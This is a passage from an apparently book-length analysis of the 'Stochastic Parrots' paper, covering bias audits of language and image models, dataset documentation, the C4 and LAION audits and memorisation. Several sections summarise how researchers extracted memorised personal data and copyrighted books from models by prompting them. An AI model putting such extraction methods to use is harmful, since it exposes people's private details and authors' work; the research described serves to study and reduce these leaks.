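The third study, *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues at Google, 2020), collected 56 English phrases for disabled people, some that advocacy groups recommend and others they advise against. Perspective gave "I am a person" a toxicity score of 0.08, "I am a deaf person" 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62. The effect was much smaller in real sentences. When the researchers replaced a pronoun in 1,000 sentences from Reddit with one of the phrases, the score rose by an average of 0.007 for recommended phrases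 and 0.057 for the others.

They also had BERT fill in the blank in sentences such as "a deaf person is ___". For most of the disability phrases, its suggestions had negative connotations more often than when the sentence mentioned no disability. To look for a possible source, they examined 4,889 online comments that mentioned mental illness. Readers had labelled 21% of these comments toxic, compared with 8% of all comments in the collection. Words about homelessness, guns and drugs were also unusually common in the comments about mental illness. BERT was not trained on these comments, so they are only suggestive evidence of where the association comes from.

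### Why audits cannot find every bias

Bender and colleagues valued such experiments but gave three reasons why no number of them could show that a model is free of bias.

Perspective, the tool Gehman's team used to score the models' output for toxicity, has biases of its own. Hutchinson's team found that it gives higher toxicity scores to text that mentions disability, so a continuation that merely mentioned a deaf person could have scored as toxic. Gehman's team knew of the problem and graded 100 machine-written passages themselves. They agreed with Perspective on 80% of them.

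An auditor also has to know in advance which groups to test, because the results won't show a prejudice that nobody thought to test for. Most studies start from the categories in American anti-discrimination law, such as race and gender, but other societies discriminate along other lines.

The last reason is political, because standards of acceptable speech change and people disagree about them. Men and women, for example, differ on what counts as sexual harassment online. Anyone who builds such a standard into an algorithm has to side with some people against others, so a safety test can only show that a model meets some people's standard.

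Later research has confirmed the first two reasons. Auditing can still be useful despite the third, because a company can state whose standard it used. All three reasons apply equally to small and large models.

### What happens when the dataset grows

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) has little evidence that larger models absorb more bias than smaller ones. Evidence that models absorb bias does not establish this. The paper makes the modest claim that size does not guarantee diversity, but it also lists stereotyping among the risks of "the rush for ever larger LMs", which suggests the stronger claim that larger models are more biased. "Larger" can mean more training data or more parameters, and researchers have since tested each.

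The best-known tests of data size used models that match images with captions. Like language models, they learn from web text, but they also learn from the pictures that go with it. Researchers can compare models of identical design trained on either of two public datasets, LAION-400M with 400 million captioned images and LAION-2B with about 2 billion. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), by Abeba Birhane and three co-authors, compared the two datasets. Hateful content was nearly 12% more common in the captions of the larger one, according to the Mozilla Foundation, where Birhane was a fellow. Birhane and her co-authors also had two models, one trained on each dataset, label photographs of faces. The average score for the label "criminal" on Black men's faces rose from 0.22 to 0.65 with the larger dataset.

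Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, repeated the test with 14 models and 597 standardised portraits of people in identical grey T-shirts. Each model had to divide its probability among eight labels: "human being", "animal", three kinds of ape, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". Training on the larger dataset made the models less likely to label people as apes and more likely to label them as criminals, though the second result depended on model size. In the larger models, the probability of "criminal" rose by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. In the smaller models, it fell by 20% and 47%.

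This is the closest anyone has come to confirming the bolder claim, but the evidence has weaknesses. All the larger models share one architecture, so the comparison between large and small models depends on that architecture. Seven of the eight labels are insulting when applied to a person, which inflates the absolute numbers, though not obviously the change from one dataset to the other. LAION's builders also changed how closely a caption had to match its image, so the datasets differ in more than size. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) found something similar with a different measure in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*. The more data a model had been trained on, the more closely its snap judgements of faces resembled people's.

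### What happens when the model grows

More parameters could increase or reduce bias. A larger model fits its training text better, including the prejudice in it. But it also relies less on crude shortcuts, and stereotypes are often shortcuts of this kind.

Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, varied model size and training data separately. They trained four versions of BERT, from 11 million to 110 million parameters, on Wikipedia, Common Crawl or both, using the same number of training steps for each. They had the models complete sentences about roughly 50 groups of people. The completions became more negative as the models grew, and were most negative in models trained on Common Crawl, some of which produced the sentence "Muslim people are dangerous". Gender stereotypes about occupations grew slightly with model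 size in the models trained on Wikipedia, where most biographies are about men, but seemed to shrink in those trained on Common Crawl.

The researchers then trained each model to detect toxic comments, which is how many companies use BERT. On this task, larger models wrongly flagged fewer harmless sentences, and the differences between groups narrowed, although sentences containing "gay" or "homosexual" remained a problem at every size. The experiment is unusually well controlled, but its largest model is about 1,600 times smaller than GPT-3.

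Other studies from those years disagree about whether larger models are more biased. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) reviews several of them. One found that size explained little of the variation in fairness, while another found that larger models did their tasks better but had stronger gender stereotypes. Gonçalves and Strubell linked both larger models and longer training to more bias.

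### Overt and covert bias

All these studies are a limited guide to the chatbots people use, because companies no longer release a model straight after it has learned to predict text. They first train this "base model" further on examples of good answers and human ratings, partly to stop it insulting people. This stage, called post-training, has affected what models openly say about groups more strongly and consistently than size has.

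Early follow-ups to the GPT-3 experiment on Muslims found mixed results in later models. *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022) reports that a version of GPT-3 with post-training wrote much less toxic text but did little better on general tests of bias. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney replicated the experiment twice with that line of models in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (2023) and found few violent completions and only a weak bias against Muslims. When they replaced the word "Muslims" with common Muslim names, violent completions became several times more frequent. The newer ChatGPT showed a much stronger bias with either wording, so bias did not fall steadily from one version to the next.

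Dialect is an indirect signal of race, as names are of religion. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers of two dialects. They gave 12 models short texts in African American English and standard American English, often with the same meaning, and prompted them to describe the writer. The prompts never mentioned race. The researchers compared these descriptions with the models' answers to direct questions about African Americans, and with surveys of Americans going back to 1933. The table shows the five adjectives most strongly associated in each case.

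| Source | Top five adjectives |
|---|---|
| Americans on African Americans, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| Americans on African Americans, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-2, asked directly | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive |
| GPT-2, judging the dialect | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-4, asked directly | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
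| GPT-4, judging the dialect | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

GPT-4's direct answers about African Americans are more favourable than any recorded in surveys of Americans, but its judgements of African American English are almost as harsh as GPT-2's. In hypothetical decisions, the models gave speakers of the dialect less prestigious jobs, convicted them more often and sentenced them to death more often. Hofmann and colleagues found that neither increasing model size nor training with human feedback reduced this hidden prejudice. Feedback improved only the direct answers, which widened the gap between them and the judgements of the dialect. The researchers also tested whether a general bias against dialects or non-standard grammar could explain the results, and concluded that it could not.

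These experiments involved no real hiring or sentencing, and an employer would rarely ask a chatbot to judge a stranger by one tweet. But applicants do write in their own words, and an employer who tested the software by asking about race would find nothing wrong. Sharese King, a co-author, told UChicago News in *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds* that "we don't have a solution yet". The study also illustrates the second limit on audits, since years of tests that named racial groups had missed the problem.

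Resnik offers an explanation of why feedback works this way. The training rewards answers that people like and penalises changes that take the model too far from its original state, because otherwise the model can drift into gibberish that happens to score well. The penalty also preserves most of what the model learned from the web, including prejudice. Resnik infers this from the design of the method and does not measure it, but it fits Hofmann and colleagues' results.

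### Current models

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirms the split between explicit and implicit bias. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews recent studies in which post-training reduced explicit bias but left implicit bias unchanged. Post-training can also overcorrect. In one experiment, post-trained models favoured women and Black people among job applicants and put applicants with disabilities at a disadvantage, while base models showed both effects much more weakly. Researchers had already found bias about disability in 2020.

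Model size has been a poor predictor of bias in most of these tests. *CoBia* (2025) used constructed conversations to bring out bias that direct questions leave hidden. It compared five versions of Alibaba's model Qwen2.5, from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, and found no clear relation between size and bias. The 32-billion-parameter version did best, but the researchers could not identify why.

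Paxton and colleagues used a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions, each about two people from different social groups. The text gives the answer to some questions, and for the rest the correct response is "unknown". Among the versions of Google's Gemma 3 they tested, accuracy rose from 39% for the smallest (1 billion parameters) to 92% for the largest (12 billion). Qwen3 improved from 49% to 89% between its smallest and largest versions. Bias did not show a similar trend with model size.

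They also found a reason to distrust low bias scores. They made 50 compressed versions of the models by storing the parameters less precisely, and 26 of these gave fewer biased answers than the originals. But 20 of the 26 also answered "unknown" more often when the text contained the answer. One question described an African truck driver paying with food-aid benefits and a Hispanic truck driver paying with an exclusive credit card, then asked who had the exclusive card. The original model picked the wrong man, and the compressed one answered that it could not tell. This counts as one fewer biased answer, although the model had only become less useful.

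One study does link bias to size. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) tested ten recent open models by either asking them to compare two groups directly or asking about one group at a time. For each method, the researchers correlated bias with the number of parameters for gender, race and religion on five datasets, giving 15 results. In the comparisons, 9 of the 15 correlations were positive and statistically significant, some as high as 0.8. With one group at a time, only 1 of the 15 was.

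Ten models from different companies are a small sample, though, and they differ in more than size. The maker seems to matter at least as much. In one comparison test, two 70-billion-parameter models built on Meta's Llama had bias scores of about 60, while OpenAI's open model with 120 billion parameters scored 3. The modest claim of 2021 has held up well, since neither more text nor more parameters has removed bias. The bolder claim, that larger models are more biased, holds on some measures but not others, and a company's choices about data and post-training can outweigh the effect of size.

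### Whether a model should mirror language or correct it

Anyone who says that post-training overcorrects is assuming some view of what a model ought to produce. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg raised the question of what models should produce in his January 2021 essay *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, which endorsed most of the Stochastic Parrots paper but questioned its focus on size. He complained that the paper treated a political opinion as settled by wanting models to reflect the world as its authors thought it should be. He argued that it is at least as reasonable to want a model that reflects language as people use it.

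Goldberg gave practical reasons for letting models learn offensive language. A model trained without slurs cannot recognise them, so it would be useless for detecting abuse. Historians and sociologists who study a society through its writings need its prejudices left in. Novels and rap lyrics contain obscenities and misogyny, and a model that writes fiction may need them too. Where such language is out of place, Goldberg would rather developers handle it in the application than in the underlying model. He also asked who would decide which expressions are unacceptable, and described the paper's own choices as North American and left-leaning.

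Several readers commented under the essay that the paper describes risks rather than prescribing what a model should output. Its section on harms contains many conditional statements, such as what may happen if a model produces abusive text and someone publishes it. The day after publishing, Goldberg added a note saying that he had read the section as a list of things a good model must not do. He wrote that most of his disagreement would disappear if the authors meant it as advice to careful users.

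The paper's text mostly supports the replies. Bender and colleagues objected to Google's blocklist partly because it removes pages where people have reclaimed slurs, which suggests they did not want to keep every slur out of models. They also said outright that every algorithmic standard of appropriate speech is political, which is close to what Goldberg accused them of hiding. But they do prescribe how to choose training data. They want developers to deliberately seek out underrepresented communities, and someone has to decide which ones. Another commenter, who liked the paper, warned that hand-picking data can replace the web's bias with the researcher's. He added that small datasets can also leave people out. A commonly used set of 1,000 German credit records, for example, will almost inevitably miss the problems of the Sorbs, a Slavic minority of about 60,000.

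The other main reply was that web text is not a fair sample of language. Bender made this point on Twitter, and one commenter developed it at length. There are about 2 billion Muslims, she wrote, and very few are violent, yet GPT-3 associated them with terrorism because of who had written the text it learned from. A model trained on such text reflects the part of the web that a crawler can reach, and calling the result "language as people use it" makes it seem more authoritative than it is.

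Goldberg replied in April that he had never assumed the data represented the world. He argued that a model trained on Reddit should reflect how people write on Reddit, which is what a researcher wants for some purposes. This position is narrower than the one many readers had taken from the essay and easier to defend, but it does not justify using the same model to answer the general public. He also conceded that models distort even their own training text by exaggerating what is common in it and neglecting what is rare, and he considered this a fault that developers should fix.

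Resnik makes a more basic objection to mirroring by comparing three statements that are all true of nurses in America today: they work in healthcare, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what "nurse" means, and the second is a harmless fact about the present. The third is also statistically accurate, but it would be wrong to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. A system that learns only which words occur together has no basis for treating the third differently from the others. Resnik concludes that developers need to build the distinction into models from the start, though he does not propose a method.

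Companies have done something close to what Goldberg suggested, with a base model that roughly mirrors its text and a corrected version for the public. The corrected versions no longer mirror people very well. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) had 18 models answer large opinion surveys as if they were members of the public, and compared their answers with those of real respondents. The models' answers were moderately kinder and more cautious than people's. All 18 leaned towards the socially approved response, and 17 were more averse to harm. The bias grew with model size, which is a problem for social scientists who now use such models in place of human respondents.

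## Undocumented training data and the rule to collect only what can be documented

Finding where a model picked up a prejudice requires examining its training text. Gehman's team could count the toxic documents in GPT-2's training set because they had access to it, but outsiders cannot do the same for GPT-3 because OpenAI never released the data. Bender and colleagues worried about a worse case, in which even the developer does not know what it has collected. They call it documentation debt when a dataset is undocumented and already too large to document afterwards. The term comes from software engineering, where programmers who skip documentation save time at first but lose it later.

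"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommends that developers set a documentation budget while planning a dataset and "only collect as much data as can be thoroughly documented within that budget". The rule sets no maximum size, so a company that spends more on documentation may collect more text. The paper cites archivists as a model of the effort involved, because they put considerable resources into choosing and describing what they keep.

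### What documentation records

Gebru and Bender, who co-wrote the paper, had already designed forms for documenting data. Gebru's datasheets are a list of questions for a dataset's makers about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, which uses suit it and who will maintain it. In 2018, Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements specifically for language data. A data statement gives the reasons for choosing the texts, the variety of language, the backgrounds of the speakers or writers, the situation in which they spoke or wrote, and the backgrounds of the people who labelled the data. A hospital in Lagos could then see that a speech system had been trained only on American speakers, and decide not to buy it.

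Bender and colleagues also wanted the record to state the developers' goals and values and to identify who could be harmed by the model's mistakes or misuse. They wrote that undocumented data "perpetuates harm without recourse". They don't explain how a record would help someone who was harmed, but an example can show how it might. Suppose a chatbot gives out a woman's home address. With a good record, she or a regulator could find out which source supplied the address, ask the developer to remove it, and see who decided to include that source and why. Without one, the developer can say it doesn't know where the address came from, and that may be true. Even with a record, she would still need a law or a cooperative company to get compensation.

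A web crawler does not collect the age, dialect or nationality of the people who wrote the pages, so nobody can complete a full data statement for them. This problem has little to do with size, since the same information would be missing from a thousand Common Crawl pages as from a billion.

### How long it would take to read the data

The claim that some datasets are too large to document has an obvious basis, which is that nobody could read them. Assume that a word takes up 6 bytes including the space after it, that a person reads 250 words a minute, and that a working year has 2,000 hours. Then:

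Working years = bytes ÷ 6 ÷ 250 ÷ 60 ÷ 2,000

| Model | Training text | Words | Reading hours | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 16 GB | 2.7 billion | 178,000 | 89 |
| GPT-3 | 570 GB | 95 billion | 6.3 million | 3,170 |
| Switch-C | 745 GB | 124 billion | 8.3 million | 4,140 |

These figures are rough. Google's own count for BERT was 3.3 billion words, which would take 110 years. But the conclusion would hold even if the figures were much further off.

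The rule would be very strict if documenting a text meant reading it. By the same arithmetic, a developer with $1 million who paid readers $15 an hour could buy about 67,000 hours, enough to read 6 GB. That would not have covered BERT's training data, and reading GPT-3's would have cost $95 million.

Someone can write a datasheet without reading the whole dataset, just as a librarian can describe a collection accurately, including its gaps, without having opened most of the books.

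### Sampling and automated search

The accuracy of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the collection. Suppose 1% of the pages in a dataset are abusive, and a researcher reads 10,000 pages at random. The estimate will fall between about 0.8% and 1.2% 95% of the time, whether the dataset has a million pages or a trillion. At 400 words a page, the reading takes one person about 270 hours, or less than two months of work.

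Software can take much larger samples. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared hateful captions in LAION's two image datasets by drawing 100,000 captions from each of the datasets' 160 files, 16 million in all, and scoring them with a program. At most about 0.6% of the captions in the smaller dataset scored as hateful, and about 0.7% in the larger.

Researchers can estimate what is common in a collection from a sample, but to find rare material they need to search the whole collection. In *GAIA Search*, Piktus, Ogundepo and colleagues (2023) built a search engine for four large collections totalling 3.4 billion documents, including C4, the cleaned web text that Google used for Switch-C. People can use it without knowing how to program. It shows only short extracts and hides personal details, to prevent people from rebuilding the documents or looking up private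 information.

Newer tools cover more text. Infini-gram (2024) counts how often an exact phrase occurs in collections of trillions of tokens. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, used it to check how common certain passages were in the training data of several open models. They could not check the newest model, OLMo 3, because Infini-gram did not yet cover its training data. OLMo 3 trained on about 6 trillion tokens, which would take a person 100,000 years to read even if each token were only half a word.

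Whether a dataset is "too large to document" depends on what a developer has to document. No dataset of 2021 was too large for a developer to record where the text came from, roughly what it contained and what the filters removed, but almost any useful dataset is too large for a developer to know about every item. Bender and colleagues asked for thorough documentation but did not say how thorough, so the rule could be either very strict or very mild. Searching a dataset, like testing for bias, finds only what somebody thinks to look for.

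### The audit of C4

A good test of the claim came within weeks of the conference. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and six colleagues, including Margaret Mitchell, set out to document C4 after it had been built. The corpus held 156 billion tokens from 365 million web pages. The paper recommended recording where the text in such a dataset came from, what it contains, and what the filters removed.

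Google's patent search supplied more text than any other website. More than a tenth of its patents came from offices that require filings in a language other than English, such as Japan's, so many were probably machine-translated. US military websites supplied about 34 million tokens. Servers in the United States hosted 51% of a sample of pages. India has one of the largest English-speaking populations, but its servers hosted only 3.4% as many pages as American ones, and Nigeria's hosted 0.03% as many. Server location is a rough guide to where writers live, since many sites rent servers abroad.

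C4 also contained answers to the tests that researchers use to compare models. For five tests that require a model to write text, between 2% and 25% of the correct answers appeared word for word in the corpus. A model trained on C4 might do well on those tests by copying. Developers therefore benefit from documenting their data, because without a record they cannot tell how good their models are.

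The audit came close to the kind of tracing that Bender and colleagues hoped for. Dodge and colleagues asked a question-answering model built on C4 294,000 questions, each requiring a choice between people of two ethnicities. The model tended to link Jewish people with favourable descriptions and Arab people with unfavourable ones. In C4, 73% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" were positive, compared with 66% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in articles from the New York Times and absent in those from Al Jazeera. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation, and they did not retrain a model on different text to see whether the bias went away. But examining the data suggested a practical remedy, which is to use a different mix of sources.

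Their most cited result concerns Google's list of "bad" words. To see whose writing the list removed, they used software that guesses the dialect of a text.

| Variety of English | Share of documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

Only 31% of the removed documents fell into groups that were mostly about sex. Others were about medicine, science, law and politics. Of a small sample of removed pages containing the word "gay", 36% were neither offensive nor sexual.

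The software had learned to identify dialects from tweets and census data, and may misjudge longer web pages. African American English made up 0.07% of the remaining documents and, by these figures, would have made up about 0.11% without the blocklist. The blocklist therefore removed a large part of the little there was, but most of the shortage either arose before Google applied it or reflects the software's difficulty in recognising the dialect on web pages.

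C4 shows that a small academic team can document a corpus of this size well enough to find serious faults in it. Nobody had done so before Google trained two of its largest models on C4. Dodge and colleagues did not claim that their documentation was complete. They left it to others to measure how much personal information and copyrighted text C4 contains, which is what an injured person would most want to know.

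### The audits of LAION

LAION, a nonprofit organisation, released a dataset of 400 million captioned images and a page for searching it in September 2021. Users soon noticed pornography in the results for innocent words. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe investigated within weeks and found, in *Multimodal datasets* (2021), that searches for "aunty", "Asian" or "big" returned images from pornographic websites, and that some results showed rape.

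LAION had said that less than 1% of the images were unsafe. To check, the three researchers collected every entry whose caption contained "Desi" (a word for people from South Asia), "Latina" or "nun", and counted those with a sexual term in the caption or web address. They found such terms in 34% of the "Desi" entries, 28% of the "Latina" entries and 16% of the "nun" entries. LAION's own software had flagged only 164 of the 11,782 "Desi" entries with sexual terms as unsafe.

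These percentages are weak evidence about the dataset as a whole, because the researchers had picked words that were already giving bad results. Their list of sexual terms included "hot" and "adult", and a simple text match for "hot" also catches "photo" and "hotel". They described the method as crude. The images they saw are stronger evidence, and were enough to show that LAION's filter had let through material that its makers would not have wanted.

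LAION nevertheless went on to build a much larger dataset, LAION-5B, with some 5.8 billion images. Stability AI paid for its development, and developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained images of child sexual abuse. For *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) compared the dataset with databases of known abuse images using digital fingerprints. Some of these match only identical files, while others also match resized or slightly altered copies. He then looked for similar images and had outside organisations verify what he found. The dataset contained at least 1,008 abuse images, according to Bloomberg Law's *Large AI Dataset Has Over 1,000 Child Abuse Images, Report Says* (2023), and there may have been thousands more.

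LAION took its datasets down and told Fortune (2023) that it wanted to make sure they were safe before republishing them. 404 Media found that LAION's leaders had discussed the risk earlier on its public chat server. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset and its images now possessed illegal material, unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid it.

A datasheet based on samples would probably have missed the illegal images. If 1,008 of 5.8 billion images are illegal, the rate is about one in 5.75 million. A random sample of 100,000 images would have had less than a 2% chance of including even one, and an auditor would have needed a sample of about 17 million for a 95% chance. Finding them all would have required searching the whole dataset with the right tool.

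The LAION case is the best argument for the rule, though it supports the part about timing more than the part about size. A dataset one-tenth as large, collected in the same careless way, would still have contained about a hundred of these images. LAION needed to check the images before release, and fingerprint matching was already available when the dataset was made. The budget matters because checking more images costs more, and an organisation that can't pay for the check should collect less. Piktus and colleagues reached a similar view about their search engine, saying that many of the ethical problems with such a tool arise because it came after the datasets and the models.

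Researchers could examine LAION's datasets only because LAION had published them. OpenAI has never released the 400 million captioned images used to train its model CLIP, which LAION was trying to imitate, so nobody outside the company knows whether they are any better. Publishing a dataset also lets researchers keep studying it for years. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) provides detailed labels for all 400 million images, to help researchers trace biases in models back to the dataset. Documenting a dataset of this size after it had been collected seemed out of reach in 2021, though the labels came four years after the dataset was published.

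### Memorisation

Until 2020, many researchers assumed that large language models would almost never repeat passages from their training data, because developers trained them on so much text and went through it so few times. If that were true, a dataset's lack of documentation would matter less to the people whose information it contained.

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed that a language model can reproduce passages from its training data. They generated 600,000 passages with GPT-2, selected 1,800 that were unusually easy for the model to predict, and checked them with OpenAI's help. Of these, 604 were copies from the training data. One gave a person's name, address, telephone number and fax number. Others came from pages that their owners had since taken off the web. All of this had once been public, but a person who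 posts a phone number for a software project has not agreed to let a language model give it to strangers. Bender and colleagues made the same point when they cited the study.

GPT-2 once wrote a news story that blamed a real murder on a man who died in a mass shooting three years after it. The model had combined two unrelated pieces of text. Documentation of the training data would have been of limited use to the man's family, because it could have led them to two accurate sources.

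The study also linked memorisation to model size. In one test, the largest GPT-2 memorised over 18 times as much as the smallest, which has about a twelfth of the parameters. The test used fewer than 30 web addresses, so the exact ratio means little. Two years later, several of the same researchers measured the effect properly in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). They tested four models, from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the same public dataset. They gave each model the beginning of a passage from that dataset and checked whether it continued the passage exactly for 50 tokens. With each tenfold increase in model size, the share of passages continued correctly rose by 19 percentage points.

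The sample contained far more repeated text than the dataset does, so the absolute numbers are too high, but model sizes can still be compared. Larger models might also just be better at guessing. To rule this out, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2, which had trained on other text. It completed 6% of them, while a model of similar size that had seen the text completed 40%. They separately estimated that the 6-billion-parameter model had memorised at least 1% of its training data.

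Besides larger models memorising more, models also memorised passages more often when the training data repeated them, and longer prompts drew out more of the memorised text. The largest model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of the original text and 65% when given 450. An auditor who lacks the training text will therefore miss much of what a model has memorised. Bender and colleagues did not mention that documentation could help auditors test models for leaks by giving them the text to test with.

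In newer measurements of 20 models in six families, Chen and colleagues confirmed that larger models memorise more than smaller ones in the same family. The version of OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters reproduced about 96,000 of the sampled passages, compared with 39,000 for the version with 1 billion. But the rate of memorisation also differed by up to a hundredfold between families, largely because of their training data. It was highest in StarCoder, which was trained only on computer code.

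A similar pattern holds when developers train a finished model further on their own small dataset. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports that a model ten times larger memorised 2.5 to 6.8 times as much, depending on the dataset.

Memorisation is the harm in this part of the argument most clearly connected to the number of parameters, because researchers have compared models of different sizes trained on identical text. It is still not a strong reason to limit size. Removing repeated passages and personal details from the data also reduces memorisation, though neither prevents it completely. Memorisation also differs a hundredfold between model families, so a developer has plenty of room to reduce it without building a smaller model.

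Memorisation of books can matter to people with a legal claim. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They counted a passage as memorised if a model given 50 tokens had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the next 50 exactly. This is a strict test, because the model has to give the correct token a probability of about 87% on average across all 50. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had memorised nearly all of *1984* and of the first Harry Potter novel. Given just the opening words, it wrote out almost the whole Harry Potter book.

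Cooper and colleagues point out that an American court could treat such a model as an illegal copy and order its destruction. They also think the variation between books makes it harder for all authors to sue together. They could do the study because the books came from Books3, a pirated collection of almost 200,000 titles that several developers are known to have used. A novelist whose work went into a secret dataset will find it much harder to learn whether she has a case.

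### Disclosure in 2025 and 2026

The size of the data is not the main obstacle to documentation. Companies could publish what they know and admit to the gaps, but most publish little. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models has scored developers since 2023 on 100 questions about their data, risk management and other practices. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

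Part of that fall may come from changes to the index. The researchers added new questions and made several old ones harder, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). They also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. The two averages are therefore not directly comparable, but 40 out of 100 is a low score on either version.

Stanford HAI reports that the scores cluster around 75, 35 and 15. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's history, so a large commercial developer can evidently answer nearly all the questions. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of the most capable models, scored in the middle. The researchers suspect that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but see nothing to gain from a very good one. The audits suggest a reason, since LAION drew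 years of criticism for faults that outsiders could find only because it had been open.

Governments have begun to require some disclosure. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies offering new general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. In the official template, companies name the large public datasets they used, give the approximate amount of each kind of material, and list the web domains from which they took the most. They have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released earlier. California's AB 2013, which has applied since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to describe their datasets on their websites, including the sources, the cleaning methods, and whether the data contain copyrighted works or personal information. The Stanford researchers finished their scoring before October 2025, only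 weeks after the European requirement began and too early for the index to reflect California's law.

Both laws require a description of the dataset as a whole, which the C4 audit showed is feasible at any size. Neither requires developers to collect less data or to finish documenting it before training starts. The laws will help large publishers more than private individuals, because the European template covers the top tenth of domains by amount of text taken. A newspaper will probably find its name on the list, but someone with a small blog will usually not learn whether a company used it.

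## Fluent text with no accountable author

Even a company with perfect records of its training data would be selling a model whose sentences nobody wrote. The fourth step of the argument concerns what readers do with such sentences. Bender and colleagues combined three claims here that people often discuss as if they were one:

- **Understanding.** A model trained only on text does not understand it.
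- **Trust.** Readers supply the meaning themselves, and so trust text for which nobody answers.
- **Research.** Work on large language models draws effort away from better ways of building language technology.

Someone can accept any one of these and reject the other two.

### Form and meaning

The claim about understanding comes from Bender and Koller's 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). The paper grew out of a long Twitter argument in 2018 and won an award at the field's main conference, according to the essay *To Dissect an Octopus*.

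Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. Meaning is the relation between a form and something outside language. They define it as a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, the purposes for which people use them. Each pair (e, i) matches an expression with an intent it can serve, and understanding e means recovering i. A second relation, C, matches each expression with its conventional meaning, the part that stays constant across uses. Listeners start from the conventional meaning and work out the intent from what they know about the speaker and the situation. When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", for example, the person has to work out that this means putting a hand inside their coat.

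A language model's training text contains expressions, but not the intents behind them or their conventional meanings. Bender and Koller conclude that a model trained only on such text cannot learn how expressions relate to either, however much text it gets.

Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to fit the conversation. Next, A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions. The octopus cannot connect the words "coconut" and "rope" with any object, so it sends "Cool idea,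 great job!", which B often wrote in reply to similar messages. A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon from a few sticks, which are all she has. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here, because a useful answer requires connecting the words to real sticks and a real bear.

In their second example, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and someone then asks it to run a program. The code does not include the results of running it, so the model has had no chance to learn what the code does.

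Bender and Koller limited their argument in ways that became important later. It does not cover models that also learn from photographs, from interaction with people, or from datasets that label how pieces of text relate to each other. They also conceded that Java code on GitHub contains unit tests, short programs that check that code gives the correct output for a given input. A learner that could recognise and interpret these tests would have "partial grounding", some connection between the code and what it does.

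The weak point is the step from "the data do not contain the intents" to "no learner could recover them". People often infer what they cannot observe from its traces, and what people write depends heavily on what they mean and on what the world is like. Bender and Koller accepted that models learn "some reflection of meaning" in this way. They thought the reflection too faint to help A fend off the bear, and tried to show this with an experiment.

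Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and got five continuations, none with the right answer. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". This prediction had already failed when they presented the paper in July 2020. In May, Brown and colleagues had reported that GPT-3, given some examples, solved every problem on a test of two-digit addition. It got about 80% right with three digits and under 10% with five. GPT-3 was also a pure language model, though it had over 200 times as many parameters as the version of GPT-2 they had tested.

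If GPT-3 got the sums right without understanding them, as a defender can reply, then GPT-2's wrong answers were not evidence that it lacked understanding. This does not refute the argument from definitions, but the argument is no longer much help in predicting what a model will be unable to do.

### Why readers trust machine-written text

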